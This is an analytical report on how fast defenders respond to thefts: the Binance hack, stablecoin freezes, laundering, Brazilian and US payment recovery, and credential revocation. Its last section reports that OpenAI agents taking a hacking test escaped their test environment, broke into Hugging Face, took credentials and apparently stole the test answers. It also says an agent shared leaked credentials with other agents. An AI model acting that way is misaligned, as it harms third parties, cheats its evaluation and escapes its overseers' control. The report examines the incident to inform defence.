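An exchange keeps part of its customers' money in hot wallets, which stay online so it can pay withdrawals. A signing system checks each withdrawal request and signs it with the wallet's key. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* points to a compromise of this system. An intruder who controls the system can make it sign withdrawals without stealing any keys.

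The hackers prepared the theft for months. According to Binance's account, summarized by The Block, they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. Crypto Valley Journal reports that on the day of the theft they tested their wallet-emptying program on two wallets, then tested the final version on a third about four hours before they began.

The transfer times in the timeline below come from Crypto Valley Journal. The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack* describes when people noticed, and Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives TRM Labs' times for the first freezes.

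| Time (UTC), October 29 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five Binance wallets send 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million, to one address |
| Shortly after 20:10 | 970,500 SOL, worth about $96 million, leaves on the Solana network |
| 20:20 | 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.47 billion, leaves; on the Tron network, the hackers take 613 million USDT within two minutes |
| 20:24 | One Ethereum transaction takes 167,464 ether, about 1.6 billion USDT and dozens of other tokens, together worth about $2.5 billion |
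| About 20:30 | Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, sees posts about the theft on X |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the nonprofit security firm SEAL, contacts Tether |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971 million USDT |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 21:15 | Binance publicly acknowledges a "potential security issue" |
| About 23:05 | A second wave of thefts begins on two smaller networks |

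Most of the money was gone in about 20 minutes. The first freeze came 56 minutes after the first transfer, but only 23 minutes after Monahan's warning. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* reports that Tether says it acted within 30 minutes of the incident, which is true only if the time is counted from the warning.

Monahan learned of the theft in a group chat of crypto investigators, where someone from another security firm mentioned strange transactions at Binance. Binance's security staff were already trying to stop the losses when Yi logged on at about half past eight. Both issuers froze hundreds of millions of dollars before Binance said anything in public. If they had waited for public confirmation, the hackers would have had at least 14 more minutes to sell USDT.

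Smaller thefts went on until around midnight, partly because a wallet permission the hackers had obtained stayed active for almost four hours.

### How an issuer blocks an address

A stablecoin's contract keeps something like a table of addresses and their balances. A transfer lowers the sender's balance and raises the recipient's.

To freeze stolen tokens, the issuer first needs the thief's address. Investigators can read this off the public ledger and pass it on within seconds. Someone at the issuer must then decide whether the evidence is good enough. If it is, an administrator signs a transaction that adds the address to the contract's deny-list. Once the network processes that transaction, the thief can no longer move the tokens.

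A freeze covers one address on one blockchain. If the thief has already moved some tokens to another address, the issuer has to find and block that address too. USDT runs on separate contracts on Ethereum and Tron, so Tether had to act on both networks.

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them. Blocking a thief's address would require the people running most of the computers on the network to adopt new rules, which is much harder than asking one company to freeze a token. This applies to ether even though thousands of other tokens on the same network have issuers, because Ethereum's own software handles ether directly.

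Ether moved to another network can be easier to freeze. Arbitrum, a separate network built on top of Ethereum, has a small Security Council with emergency powers over its software. After the Binance theft, the council froze 8,426 ether there, worth about $20 million. Most of the hackers' ether was on Ethereum itself, where the council could not freeze it.

Tether returns stolen money by destroying the frozen tokens and issuing replacements. An administrator of USD1, the stablecoin of the Trump-linked company World Liberty Financial, can instead move frozen tokens directly out of an address without the holder's key. Financial Watch's *USD1 Administrator Moves $27.8 Million From Binance Hacker Wallet* (2026) describes the December 1 transfer, the first use of this power after the theft.

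Coin Insider's *$27.82M in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves* reported that the tokens left the receiving address five minutes later and that nobody had independently confirmed who controlled the next wallet. Jeong reports that Binance then announced it had received the $27.8 million, its first recovery from the theft.

Tether's wider record suggests that frozen money often isn't recovered, or at least not soon. The company says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in all, including the Binance money, and returned about 1.2 billion USDT from fraud and theft to owners and law enforcement. That is less than a quarter of the amount frozen, even without the recent Binance freeze.

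### What each company froze

The table gives the amounts that IBTimes UK reported shortly after the theft. The two totals are TRM Labs' estimates.

| Who froze it | Asset | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | USDT | More than $1.57 billion |
| Circle | USDC | More than $800 million |
| World Liberty Financial | USD1 | About $27 million |
| Ripple | Stablecoins | No separate figure |
| *All four stablecoin companies* | | *About $2.67 billion* |
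| Arbitrum's Security Council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token | No dollar figure |
| *Total* | | *About $2.7 billion* |

The three stated stablecoin amounts add up to about $2.4 billion. The remaining $270 million or so must be Ripple's share plus whatever Tether and Circle froze beyond the round numbers they announced. According to Financial Express' *Binance hack*, Yi said Ripple had frozen around $200 million, which would account for most of the remainder.

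Other counts are somewhat higher than TRM's $2.7 billion, which covers four stablecoin companies and Arbitrum. Binance at first said that its partners had helped freeze roughly $3 billion, but later put the amount "frozen or intercepted" at about $2.85 billion. Elliptic also counts $2.85 billion in assets frozen or seized. A court in Abu Dhabi was considering assets frozen by 18 companies, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*. Smaller freezes at the other companies may explain the gap, though neither tracing company has published a full reconciliation.

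Estimates of the total loss differ too. TRM puts it at $6.36 billion across ten blockchains and Elliptic at $6.43 billion across eleven. Chainalysis first estimated $5.9 billion, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). The frozen share is 42 percent using TRM's figures, 44 percent using Elliptic's and 48 percent using Binance's first figures. These differences are too small to affect the argument, and the rest of this section uses Elliptic's figures unless otherwise noted.

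Two weeks after the theft, the FBI said it had seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen crypto, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026) reports the Justice Department's announcement that courts had authorized it to "seize or restrain" that amount from the $2.7 billion already frozen. This gave the government a firmer legal hold on the tokens, which the hackers had been unable to use since the first night.

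### Selling before the freeze

The hackers knew that Tether and Circle could freeze the stablecoins they issue, so they hurried to exchange these for coins without an issuer. By the time of the first freezes, they had converted about $786 million of stablecoins into ether and TRX, the Tron network's own coin.

They did much of this on decentralized exchanges such as Uniswap, where a trader deals with a program instead of a company. The program holds a pool of two tokens and sets the price from how much of each is left. In the simplest design, it keeps the product of the two quantities constant, so the more of one token a trader puts in, the less of the other they get for each additional dollar.

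Suppose a pool holds $600 million in USDT and $600 million in ether. If a thief sells 100 million USDT to it, the USDT side grows to 700 million, so the ether side has to shrink to six-sevenths of its original size. The thief receives the other seventh, worth about $86 million, and loses 14 percent. Selling 600 million USDT at once would bring in only half the ether, for a loss of 50 percent. In general, a seller loses the fraction *s* / (*p* + *s*), where *s* is the amount sold and *p* is the amount of the same token already in the pool.

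A seller who spreads out sales gets a better price, because other traders bring the pool's price back to the market level between sales. The Binance hackers could not wait, and Elliptic found that they exchanged 434 million USDT for 160,451 ether through Uniswap, a similar service called 1inch and professional trading firms, at 12 to 26 percent below the market price. At the day's price of roughly $2,300, that ether was worth about $370 million, so the hackers gave up more than $60 million to convert the money into a form Tether could not freeze.

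On Tron, they swapped another 234 million USDT for 638 million TRX, bringing the USDT they sold on the two networks to 668 million. They had stolen about 2.23 billion USDT on those networks, which leaves about 1.56 billion, almost exactly the amount Tether says it froze. The three figures come from different companies, so the match is good evidence that the USDT counts are about right.

The hackers also borrowed from Aave, a program that makes loans against collateral, with no credit checks and no fixed repayment date. They deposited 59.9 million stolen USDT and borrowed 19,762 ether, worth about $44 million, which they presumably never meant to repay. Giving up the USDT for that ether is like selling it at a 27 percent discount, slightly worse than their worst ordinary sale.

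But borrowing against the USDT, like selling it, passes the risk of a freeze to other people. The USDT now sits in a pool shared with Aave's other depositors, so freezing it would hurt them and not the thief. Aave temporarily paused the affected markets, but its lenders had not lost money because the collateral was worth more than the loan.

The conversion was fast but far from complete. About 1.18 billion USDT and 823 million USDC never left the first address that received them, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*. Circle seems to have frozen all the USDC from the largest theft of that token, while almost a third of the USDT got away. Given how much the hackers lost on the sales they did make, one likely reason they left $2 billion behind is that the markets could not absorb it within the hour at any reasonable price. They may also have expected more time.

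Either way, the large size of the theft helped the defenders, because a thief with only $5 million in USDT could have sold all of it in minutes at close to full price.

### The money nobody froze

The hackers, or people laundering money for them, held the other $3.6 billion, 56 percent of the total. Over the following weeks they mostly converted other coins into bitcoin and then began to hide where the bitcoin had come from.

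The thieves got rid of the smaller coins first. By November 6 they had converted or mixed nearly all the stolen SOL. By November 9 they had exchanged about 150 million of the 233 million XRP, mostly for bitcoin. Much of the XRP went through THORChain, a service that swaps coins between blockchains with no company in the middle that could refuse the trade.

This kind of swap also makes tracing harder, because the trail on one blockchain ends when the thief pays in, and investigators have to work out which payment on another blockchain matches the thief's. In a third of the complex cases that Elliptic (2025) studied, money crossed more than three blockchains. The money stolen from Binance had crossed at least 16 within about a week, in more than 65,000 transactions.

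Someone was opening a new wallet every 30 seconds and making a transfer every 10 seconds, which led to speculation that AI agents were laundering the money. Ordinary scripts can do both, and Elliptic rejected the idea. It said the process was clearly automated but that nothing it had seen "shows an AI agent making decisions".

Hiding bitcoin is slower. The hackers' main method has been CoinJoin, which combines several people's payments in a single transaction. If ten people each put in one bitcoin and each receive one at a new address, an observer has only a one in ten chance of correctly matching any one person's old address to their new one.

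Mixing stolen coins with other people's money works less well for very large amounts, because a thief with thousands of bitcoin needs a lot of that money to hide among. If eight of the ten coins going in are stolen, eight of the ten coming out are too, and an exchange could reasonably treat all ten with suspicion.

The mixing nevertheless sped up. About 130 bitcoin had gone through CoinJoin by November 9. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports that Elliptic's next count was at least 2,310 bitcoin, worth $149 million, about 90 percent of it mixed in the previous four days. The total had reached at least $247 million by November 20. Tom Robinson, Elliptic's founder, noticed that the mixing was increasingly concentrated in certain hours of the day. He thought this might mean that the hackers were handing the money to launderers, possibly in China,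 but said the timing alone was not enough to tell.

On November 20, about $2.35 billion was still in wallets that Elliptic linked to the theft, where defenders could see it but had not been able to take it. Elliptic thought the hackers probably still controlled most of it and found little evidence that anyone had turned the stolen crypto into cash. The original 18,270 bitcoin had not moved from its 19 wallets by December 2.

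The $2.35 billion is well below the roughly $3 billion that Elliptic had found in such wallets on November 9, but laundering explains only part of the drop. Bitcoin's price also fell, from about $75,000 on November 9 to $64,500 at the time of the count that CoinLab reported, which cut the value of the bitcoin the hackers had left alone by around $190 million.

A fall in price reduces what the thieves can buy, but it takes none of the stolen assets back from them, and a rise would reverse it. It is therefore safer to measure the share they keep at prices on the night of the theft.

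At those prices, the hackers kept at most 56 percent, before subtracting their losses on hurried sales. If money in known wallets counts as unusable, the lower estimate is the $247 million they had mixed, or about 4 percent of the theft, plus an unknown amount that had left the linked wallets in other ways. Three weeks after the theft, they could move most of what they had kept but had apparently spent very little.

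### Why defenders froze so much less after Bybit

The same group stole $1.5 billion from Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Elliptic says only about 3 percent of the Bybit money was frozen, compared with 44 percent at Binance. It attributes the difference to the mix of assets, because the Bybit hackers took mainly ether, while more than half of the Binance loss was in stablecoins.

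If 54 percent of Binance's $6.43 billion loss was in stablecoins, the hackers took about $3.47 billion of them. They converted $786 million before the issuers could freeze them, which left about $2.69 billion. That is close to TRM's separate count of $2.67 billion in frozen stablecoins. Defenders therefore froze about 77 percent of the stolen stablecoins.

The other assets were worth about $2.96 billion. Elliptic's total of $2.85 billion frozen or seized leaves only $160 million to $180 million for them, or 5 to 6 percent of their value. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one company's count from another's, but it is close to the 3 percent at Bybit and to Bybit's own figure of 3.84 percent, given in MPost's *Bybit Reports Majority Of $1.4B In Stolen Funds Remain Traceable* (2025).

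Defenders therefore did only slightly better with ether, bitcoin and similar coins in 2026 than in 2025. If they had frozen 3 percent of those coins in the Binance case and the same 77 percent of the stablecoins, they would have frozen 43 percent overall instead of 44. As Elliptic says, the mix of assets explains nearly all of the difference between the two cases.

Response time still mattered. The mix of stolen assets limited what issuers could freeze to about 54 percent, and their speed determined how close they came to that limit. If Tether and Circle had taken a day, the hackers might have sold most of their stablecoins, and the result could have been much more like that of the Bybit theft.

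The 44 percent share is a poor guide to the next theft because it depended heavily on what Binance happened to keep in its hot wallets. A thief who gets into a wallet full of bitcoin will probably keep far more, however quickly stablecoin issuers react. Even with such a high share, the Binance hackers were left with more than twice as much money as they had taken from Bybit in total.

The Bybit theft is also the best available guide to what may happen to the rest of the Binance money. The Bybit hackers laundered 499,000 ether in ten days. By April 2025 they had turned about 343,000 ether into 10,003 bitcoin, spread across 35,772 wallets with an average of about 0.28 bitcoin each. Turning the money into cash took months. Two months after the theft, Bybit said it could still trace 69 percent of the money and had lost track of 28 percent. If the unfrozen Binance money disappears at the same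 rate, about $1 billion of it will be untraceable by the end of December 2026.

Exchanges can freeze stolen ether when it arrives, but some have missed large opportunities to do so. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that about $900 million in ether stolen by North Korean hackers had reached five Binance accounts during laundering, according to Asia Business Daily's *Evidence Suggests Binance Involved in Laundering Over 1 Trillion Won*. That is more than half the value of the Bybit theft, so the low frozen share for ether probably reflects missed chances at exchanges as well as the lack of an issuer.

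## How fast the response must be

Tether and Circle froze most of the stablecoins stolen from Binance because they acted before the thieves could sell them. A freeze can still work after the money first moves, as long as the money hasn't reached a form or place where nobody can stop it. Reaching that point may take minutes with Brazil's instant payments, and often takes days with US bank transfers and stolen crypto.

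### Crypto thefts in 2025 and 2026

Global Ledger's *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026) covers 255 crypto thefts from 2025, worth $4.04 billion. In about 195 of them, or 76 percent, the thieves moved the money before the theft became public. The fastest moved it in 2 seconds.

The average times are much longer. Thieves first moved the money after about 17 hours, the theft became public after about 36 hours, and the first money reached an exchange or a mixer after 5.2 days. Some very slow cases probably pull these averages up, since 28 percent of the thieves had made their last deposit at an exchange or mixer within a day.

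The 76 percent figure overstates the defenders' disadvantage. The first move may only take the money to another of the thief's wallets, where an issuer can still freeze a stablecoin. In about 20 percent of the thefts, all the money had reached an exchange or mixer before the public knew. Defenders can also respond before a theft is public, as the two issuers did in the Binance case.

Victims got back only about 7 percent of the value stolen in 2025. A lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because on average more than three and a half days passed between the public disclosure of a theft and the first deposit at an exchange or mixer. Another likely reason is that coins such as bitcoin and ether have no issuer to freeze them, so more warning does little good.

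Sypalo and Syrotin (2026), in *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, give Global Ledger's figures for the following year.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts counted | 119 | 224 |
| Average time from theft to public disclosure | 37.2 hours | 17.7 hours |
| Average time from disclosure to first deposit at an exchange or mixer | 50.8 hours | 75.5 hours |
| Thefts with some money recovered | 5 (4.2%) | 16 (7.1%) |
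| Share of stolen value recovered | 4.6% | 10.86% |

Defenders had about 25 more hours between disclosure and the first deposit in 2026 than in 2025, mostly because thefts were disclosed earlier. Adding the intervals from theft to disclosure and from disclosure to first deposit gives about 88 hours in 2025 and 93 in 2026, so thieves slowed down very little, although Sypalo and Syrotin suggest that early publicity makes them more cautious.

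Recoveries rose over the same period, from 5 of 119 cases to 16 of 224, though Sypalo and Syrotin say their data do not establish that faster reporting alone was the cause. With so few recoveries, a gap this large would still turn up roughly three times in ten if the chance of recovering something had been the same in both periods.

The rise in recovered value is larger, but the Bybit theft distorts it. That theft accounted for nearly half of the roughly $3 billion stolen in the first half of 2025, and defenders froze very little of the money taken from Bybit. Without it, the recovered share for that half-year could have been as high as 9 percent. Global Ledger's full-year total implies that victims recovered around 12 percent in the second half of 2025. That is slightly more than in 2026, so recovery did not improve further in 2026 if the company counted it the same way throughout.

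Several recoveries also had causes other than speed. In three of the 2026 cases, the attackers returned the money for a bounty of about 10 percent. In another, Arbitrum's Security Council froze $71 million stolen from Kelp DAO, a crypto investment service. If Sypalo and Syrotin count that money as recovered, it makes up about half of their total of roughly $143 million, although a decision on what to do with it was still pending.

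### Instant payments in Brazil

Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. A payment arrives within seconds, and the sender's bank cannot reverse it. Fraud victims can file a claim with their own bank, which notifies the receiving bank. That bank blocks whatever is still in the account and later returns it. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) cites central bank data showing that this procedure returned 8.96 percent of the money in accepted claims in 2025.

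The money has usually left the account by the time the block arrives. Criminals have it paid into a mule account, which belongs to someone who receives stolen money and passes it on. In a case from the central bank's training material, four mules received money from five victims and forwarded it two to four minutes later. The ring moved R$863,000 through four steps in under five hours.

The central bank publishes totals but not individual transfers, so Zeimarani and colleagues built a simulation of the system with 1.08 million accounts making about 36 million transfers in 30 days. Simulated mules forward stolen money after a median of 3 minutes, a figure from the training case. The researchers adjusted four other settings to match published data for 2025, then checked the results in new random runs. At full size, the simulated claims procedure returned 9.6 percent of the money claimed, close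 to the real 9 percent.

They first simulated a system in which banks let every payment through. Victims recovered 6.5 percent of the stolen money through claims and another 15 percent through precautionary blocks, which a receiving bank can place on a suspicious payment before anyone complains. Victims lost the remaining 78.5 percent. The 6.5 percent is lower than the 9.6 percent because it is a share of everything stolen, including money that victims claimed too late or had already recovered through a precautionary block.

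The researchers tuned the simulation to the real recovery figures, so this split is not independent evidence of how much Brazilians lose. It is more useful for working out which delays matter.

The longest delay is usually the time the victim takes to report. In the simulation, 35 percent of victims report quickly, after a median of 20 minutes, and the others take a median of five days. The banks then need one to three minutes to notify each other. Even if they did so instantly, a typical quick victim's report would come 17 minutes after a typical mule had forwarded the money.

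Rules that took effect in February 2026 sped up the banks' part of the response. Customers can file a claim in their banking app, and the receiving bank has to block the money as soon as it gets the notice. Previously, it could analyze the case first, which sometimes took a day. In the simulation, the new rules only raised the recovery rate for claims from 9.6 to 11.4 percent.

Since May, banks have also had to block the accounts that the first mule sent the money to. Adding this rule raised the simulated rate to 23.7 percent, so in this model, blocking these later accounts helped much more than blocking the first account sooner.

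That comparison is uncertain. The 23.7 percent depends on an assumption about how many accounts the money passes through, and the central bank had not yet published results under the May rule. The actual recovery rate from February to April was 14.2 percent, well above the simulated 11.4 percent, so the model may understate the benefit of speed. But the claims had also changed, since fewer were accepted and the average amount was larger, and some banks had not yet adopted the new procedure.

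### Bank transfers in the United States

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks banks to freeze money that victims have sent to fraudsters. It handled 3,900 cases in 2025, with $1.16 billion at stake, and banks froze $679 million, or 58 percent, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The figure was 61 percent for transfers within the United States, and subtracting those leaves about 52 percent for international ones. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* calls the frozen share a "recovery rate", but it doesn't measure how much money was returned.

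These results are far better than the 9 percent for Pix, probably partly because the money often stays in the receiving account for longer. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. They reported the fraud to their bank, and their real lawyers tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. When the FBI team asked that bank for a freeze, the full amount was still in the account.

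FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, says it is most likely to stop or recover a fraudulent wire if the transfer is reported to law enforcement within 72 hours. A Pix victim who waited that long would almost always be too late to catch the money in the first account.

The other reason is that the FBI's figure covers selected cases. The team acts only on complaints that are complete and meet certain thresholds. Two kinds of call-center fraud alone cost victims more than $2.9 billion in 2025, well over twice the amount at stake in all the team's cases. The 58 percent is good evidence that defenders can often freeze bank money when they hear of a fraud early, but it is not an estimate of how much American fraud victims get back in general.

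A freeze can also protect later victims. In March 2025 the team had a bank freeze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. A city government in Oregon was then tricked into wiring over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the sending bank recalled it.

Thieves can avoid this weakness by spreading the money out from the start. The FBI reports that when criminals take over someone's bank account, they may send 50 or more payments at once to accounts at several banks. Defenders then have many accounts to freeze even before any mule forwards the money.

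### The four parts of the delay

The response delay runs from the start of a compromise to the first effective countermeasure, and it has four parts:

- **Detection:** someone, or a monitoring program, notices unusual activity.
- **Attribution:** investigators establish that it is a theft and which accounts hold the money. They can identify the thief later.
- **Decision:** someone with the power to act accepts the evidence.
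- **Execution:** the freeze or block takes effect.

In the Binance case, detection and attribution took the 33 minutes before Taylor Monahan warned Tether. Tether's decision and its execution took another 23.

Monitoring software still required human judgment that night. Tom McLouth, an analyst at Chainalysis, described the response at a conference in Bangkok covered by The National. His team received an automated alert within the first hour, but the transfers could have been Binance moving assets between its own wallets. The team had to make what McLouth called "the human decision" about whether to label them as suspected stolen funds.

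The choice was difficult because Binance's own system had signed the withdrawals, so they looked valid on the blockchain. A mistaken label could have led other companies to freeze billions of dollars belonging to Binance's customers.

The slowest part of the response varies by system. For Pix, it is usually detection, because many victims take days to notice or report a fraud. When money crosses borders, it is often the decision. An international request to the FBI goes through an automated check, a check by the Recovery Asset Team, and then coordination with FinCEN, according to the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process*. Thanatus Kangruambutr, a Thai police investigator, said of such cases, "When we just finish writing the paperwork, the money is gone."

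Speeding up one part of the response does little good if another part takes much longer. Cutting a stablecoin issuer's own response time from 20 minutes to one would have mattered a great deal at Binance, but it would hardly matter in a theft that nobody noticed for two days.

Defenders can save time by doing some of the work in parallel. Antonio Alvarez Lorenzo, Binance's deputy chief compliance officer, said the company's security staff, tracing companies and other partners worked at the same time. An issuer could also start checking an address while investigators are still confirming the theft, so that it can decide faster once they are sure.

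### What automation changes

Elliptic argues from the pattern of transfers that ordinary scripts, not AI agents, laundered the Binance money. *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, reports that the transfers came at fixed intervals and in preset amounts, with pauses that resembled a human work schedule. New methods appeared in stages, several hours apart.

When a swap failed, the scripts sent the same transaction again, whereas a capable AI agent might have worked out why and tried another route, according to Coin-Turk's *Elliptic, Binance saldırısında yapay zeka izi bulunmadığını açıkladı*. Elliptic could not tell who or what had chosen the services the scripts used, including six cross-chain bridges they started using within 100 minutes on October 30.

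This is fairly good evidence that no AI agent was directing each transfer, but much weaker evidence that AI played no part, because a script looks the same on the blockchain whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

AI agents would probably do little to speed up a thief's first move, which already takes only seconds in the fastest cases. They could help more in the following hours and days, when a thief has to find new routes after a failed swap or a freeze. An agent could do that at night, without waiting for a person to rewrite the script. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* similarly predicts that the time between a theft and the spread of the money across blockchains may shrink further as such agents become common.

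Defenders have also automated parts of the response. In September 2026 Elliptic launched Decode, an AI agent that investigators can ask who owns a crypto address or where its money went. The company says Decode takes seconds to answer questions that used to take an analyst hours. This could make attribution much faster, but an analyst still decides where an investigation goes next and closes the case.

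At THORChain, a coin-swapping service, the response was fully automated. In the first half of 2026, the operator of one of the network's machines reconstructed a private key and caused a $10.7 million loss. Sypalo and Syrotin report that software monitoring the network's solvency halted trading within minutes.

Automation was easier there than at Binance for two reasons. A solvency check compares what a service holds with what it owes, so a large shortfall is a much clearer sign of trouble than a large transfer from an exchange's wallet. Briefly stopping trades is also easier to undo than freezing someone's money and leaving them to prove it is theirs.

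Pix lets a bank hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night while an analyst reviews it. The thief cannot disperse the money during the hold, but the payment goes through if nobody reaches a decision in time.

In a simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, a machine-learning program scored every payment, blocked the most suspicious ones and sent others to a team of six analysts. Victims lost 12 percent of the stolen money, compared with 78.5 percent when banks let everything through. The true benefit is probably smaller, because every simulated bank used the same rule and the scoring program was very accurate. With a less accurate program, victims lost 57 percent.

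Waiting for analysts seriously slowed the response. With only three analysts, 77 percent of the alerts expired before anyone reviewed them, and losses rose to 32 percent. When the bank kept the usual number of working hours but spread them evenly over the day, 52 percent expired. Matching shifts to the times when most payments arrived cut that to 2 percent.

AI systems that could review alerts as well as the analysts would largely remove this bottleneck, but an inaccurate automatic system could do more harm than the fraud. With the least accurate scoring program in the study, the blocking rule refused about 423,000 legitimate payments in 20 days. The researchers estimated that the harm to those customers and the remaining fraud losses together came to 7.8 times the amount criminals were trying to steal.

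## Whether revoking keys ends an intruder's access

Revoking a stolen key stops an intruder from using that key, often within seconds, but it does not remove an administrator account the intruder has created or retrieve copied files. Revocation helped Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Binance replaced a hacked laptop and reset its owner's credentials in June, but still lost $6.3 billion in October.

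How fast a revocation takes effect depends on which systems have to receive it. A password revocation has to reach only one company's systems, a web certificate revocation has to reach every visitor's browser, and the revocation of a permission on a crypto wallet has to reach the blockchain network.

### Passwords and access tokens

Changing a password stops an intruder from logging in with the old one, but an intruder who has already logged in may still have access. At login, most services issue a token, a string of characters that stands in for the password on later requests. Changing the password ends the intruder's session only if the service also cancels that token.

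Some services look up every token in a central database, so deleting the entry stops the token at once. Others issue signed tokens, which contain the holder's permissions and an expiry time. Any system that trusts the issuer can check the signature without contacting the issuer. This is convenient for a company with thousands of machines, but a cancelled token keeps working on each machine until that machine receives the cancellation or the token expires. Issuers therefore often limit signed tokens to an hour or less.

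An intruder who steals the signing key itself can make new tokens with any permissions, so cancelling existing tokens doesn't end their access. Defenders have to replace the key and make every system reject tokens signed with the old one.

### Leaked secrets that still work

Owners often don't revoke leaked credentials. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them, counted about 28.6 million new ones in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), it also retested credentials that had worked when it first found them. Of those from 2025, 77 percent still worked, as did 64 percent of those from 2022.

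A year earlier, Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* (2025) put the figure for 2022 at 70 percent. If the two counts are comparable, only about one in twelve of the still-active credentials stopped working over the following year.

One reason owners don't revoke leaked keys is fear of disrupting their own software. Several programs may use the same key, and any that still has the old one stops working when the owner revokes it. In a press release, GitGuardian (2026) mainly blames the lack of a workable procedure for replacing leaked credentials. A single infected computer can also leave owners with many secrets to replace. Among machines compromised in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages, 44 percent held more than 10 secrets and 5 percent held more than 100.

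These numbers are weak evidence of how well revocation works once a victim has noticed a break-in. Many owners may not know about the leak, and some of the credentials may not give access to anything important. GitGuardian also benefits if companies worry about leaked credentials. But old leaks can help intruders. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, one of the company's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the site, and shared the credentials with other agents.

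### Web certificates and the move to expiry

A web certificate, issued by an organization called a certificate authority, links a website's name to a cryptographic key so that a browser can check that it has reached the real site. Someone who steals a site's private key can impersonate the site to anyone whose connection they can intercept. The owner can ask the authority to revoke the certificate, but this protects visitors only if their browsers receive notice of the revocation.

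Browsers have often checked whether a certificate has been revoked by contacting the authority that issued it while the page loads. If no answer arrives, many accept the certificate anyway, because refusing would make the site unreachable whenever the authority had a technical problem. An attacker who can intercept the connection can also block the answer, so this check is weakest against the attackers most able to use a stolen key.

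The Heartbleed flaw, made public in April 2014, let anyone read parts of a vulnerable web server's memory, sometimes including its private key, without leaving a trace. Owners had to assume that someone had stolen their keys. Liang Zhang and colleagues examined certificates from the million most popular websites that year. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced fewer than 27 percent of the vulnerable certificates and revoked fewer than 13 percent. Revocations also dropped sharply at weekends.

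Even owners who revoked a certificate promptly could not count on browsers to reject it. In 2015 Yabing Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that many did not properly check whether a certificate had been revoked. None of the mobile browsers checked at all. Some browsers now download lists of revoked certificates in the background, which helps, but coverage varies.

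The industry has responded mainly by making certificates expire sooner. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, also offers certificates that last about six days.

If a thief takes a key at a random point in a certificate's life, the certificate stays valid after the theft for half of that life on average. That is 199 days under the old limit, about 24 under the 2029 limit and 3 for a six-day certificate. The certificate then expires even if nobody notices the theft or receives a revocation list. But servers usually renew their certificates automatically, so an intruder who still controls the server can take the new key too.

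### How Hugging Face found and removed the agents

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July break-in. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents between July 9 and July 13, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and apparently broke in to steal the answers.

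According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), about two-thirds of the actions took place on the weekend of July 11 and 12. Hugging Face could have seen little of the first day's activity, because the agents were still getting out of OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base on someone else's server. Once they could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They took cloud and cluster credentials, as well as credentials for the company's private network, code repositories and internal messaging.

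Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the break-in. The last action the company reconstructed was on Monday afternoon, July 13. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

To know what to revoke, Hugging Face had to work out which credentials the agents had touched. It first gave the logs to leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own computers. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and using its own computers also kept the stolen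 credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

A delay at this stage can prolong an intrusion, because a stolen credential keeps working until someone notices the theft. The filters may therefore have helped the attacker in this case, even though they exist to stop attacks. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready that they can run themselves, but it did not conclude that hosted models should drop the filters.

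The agents' carelessness made the analysis easier. They had left encryption keys behind, according to a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, summarized in Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*. Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside server they had used as a base. If the intruder had been more careful, Hugging Face might have had a much less complete list of what to revoke.

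Even this list might have been incomplete, so Hugging Face was sensible to replace other secrets as a precaution, though this meant more work and more risk of breaking something. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens.

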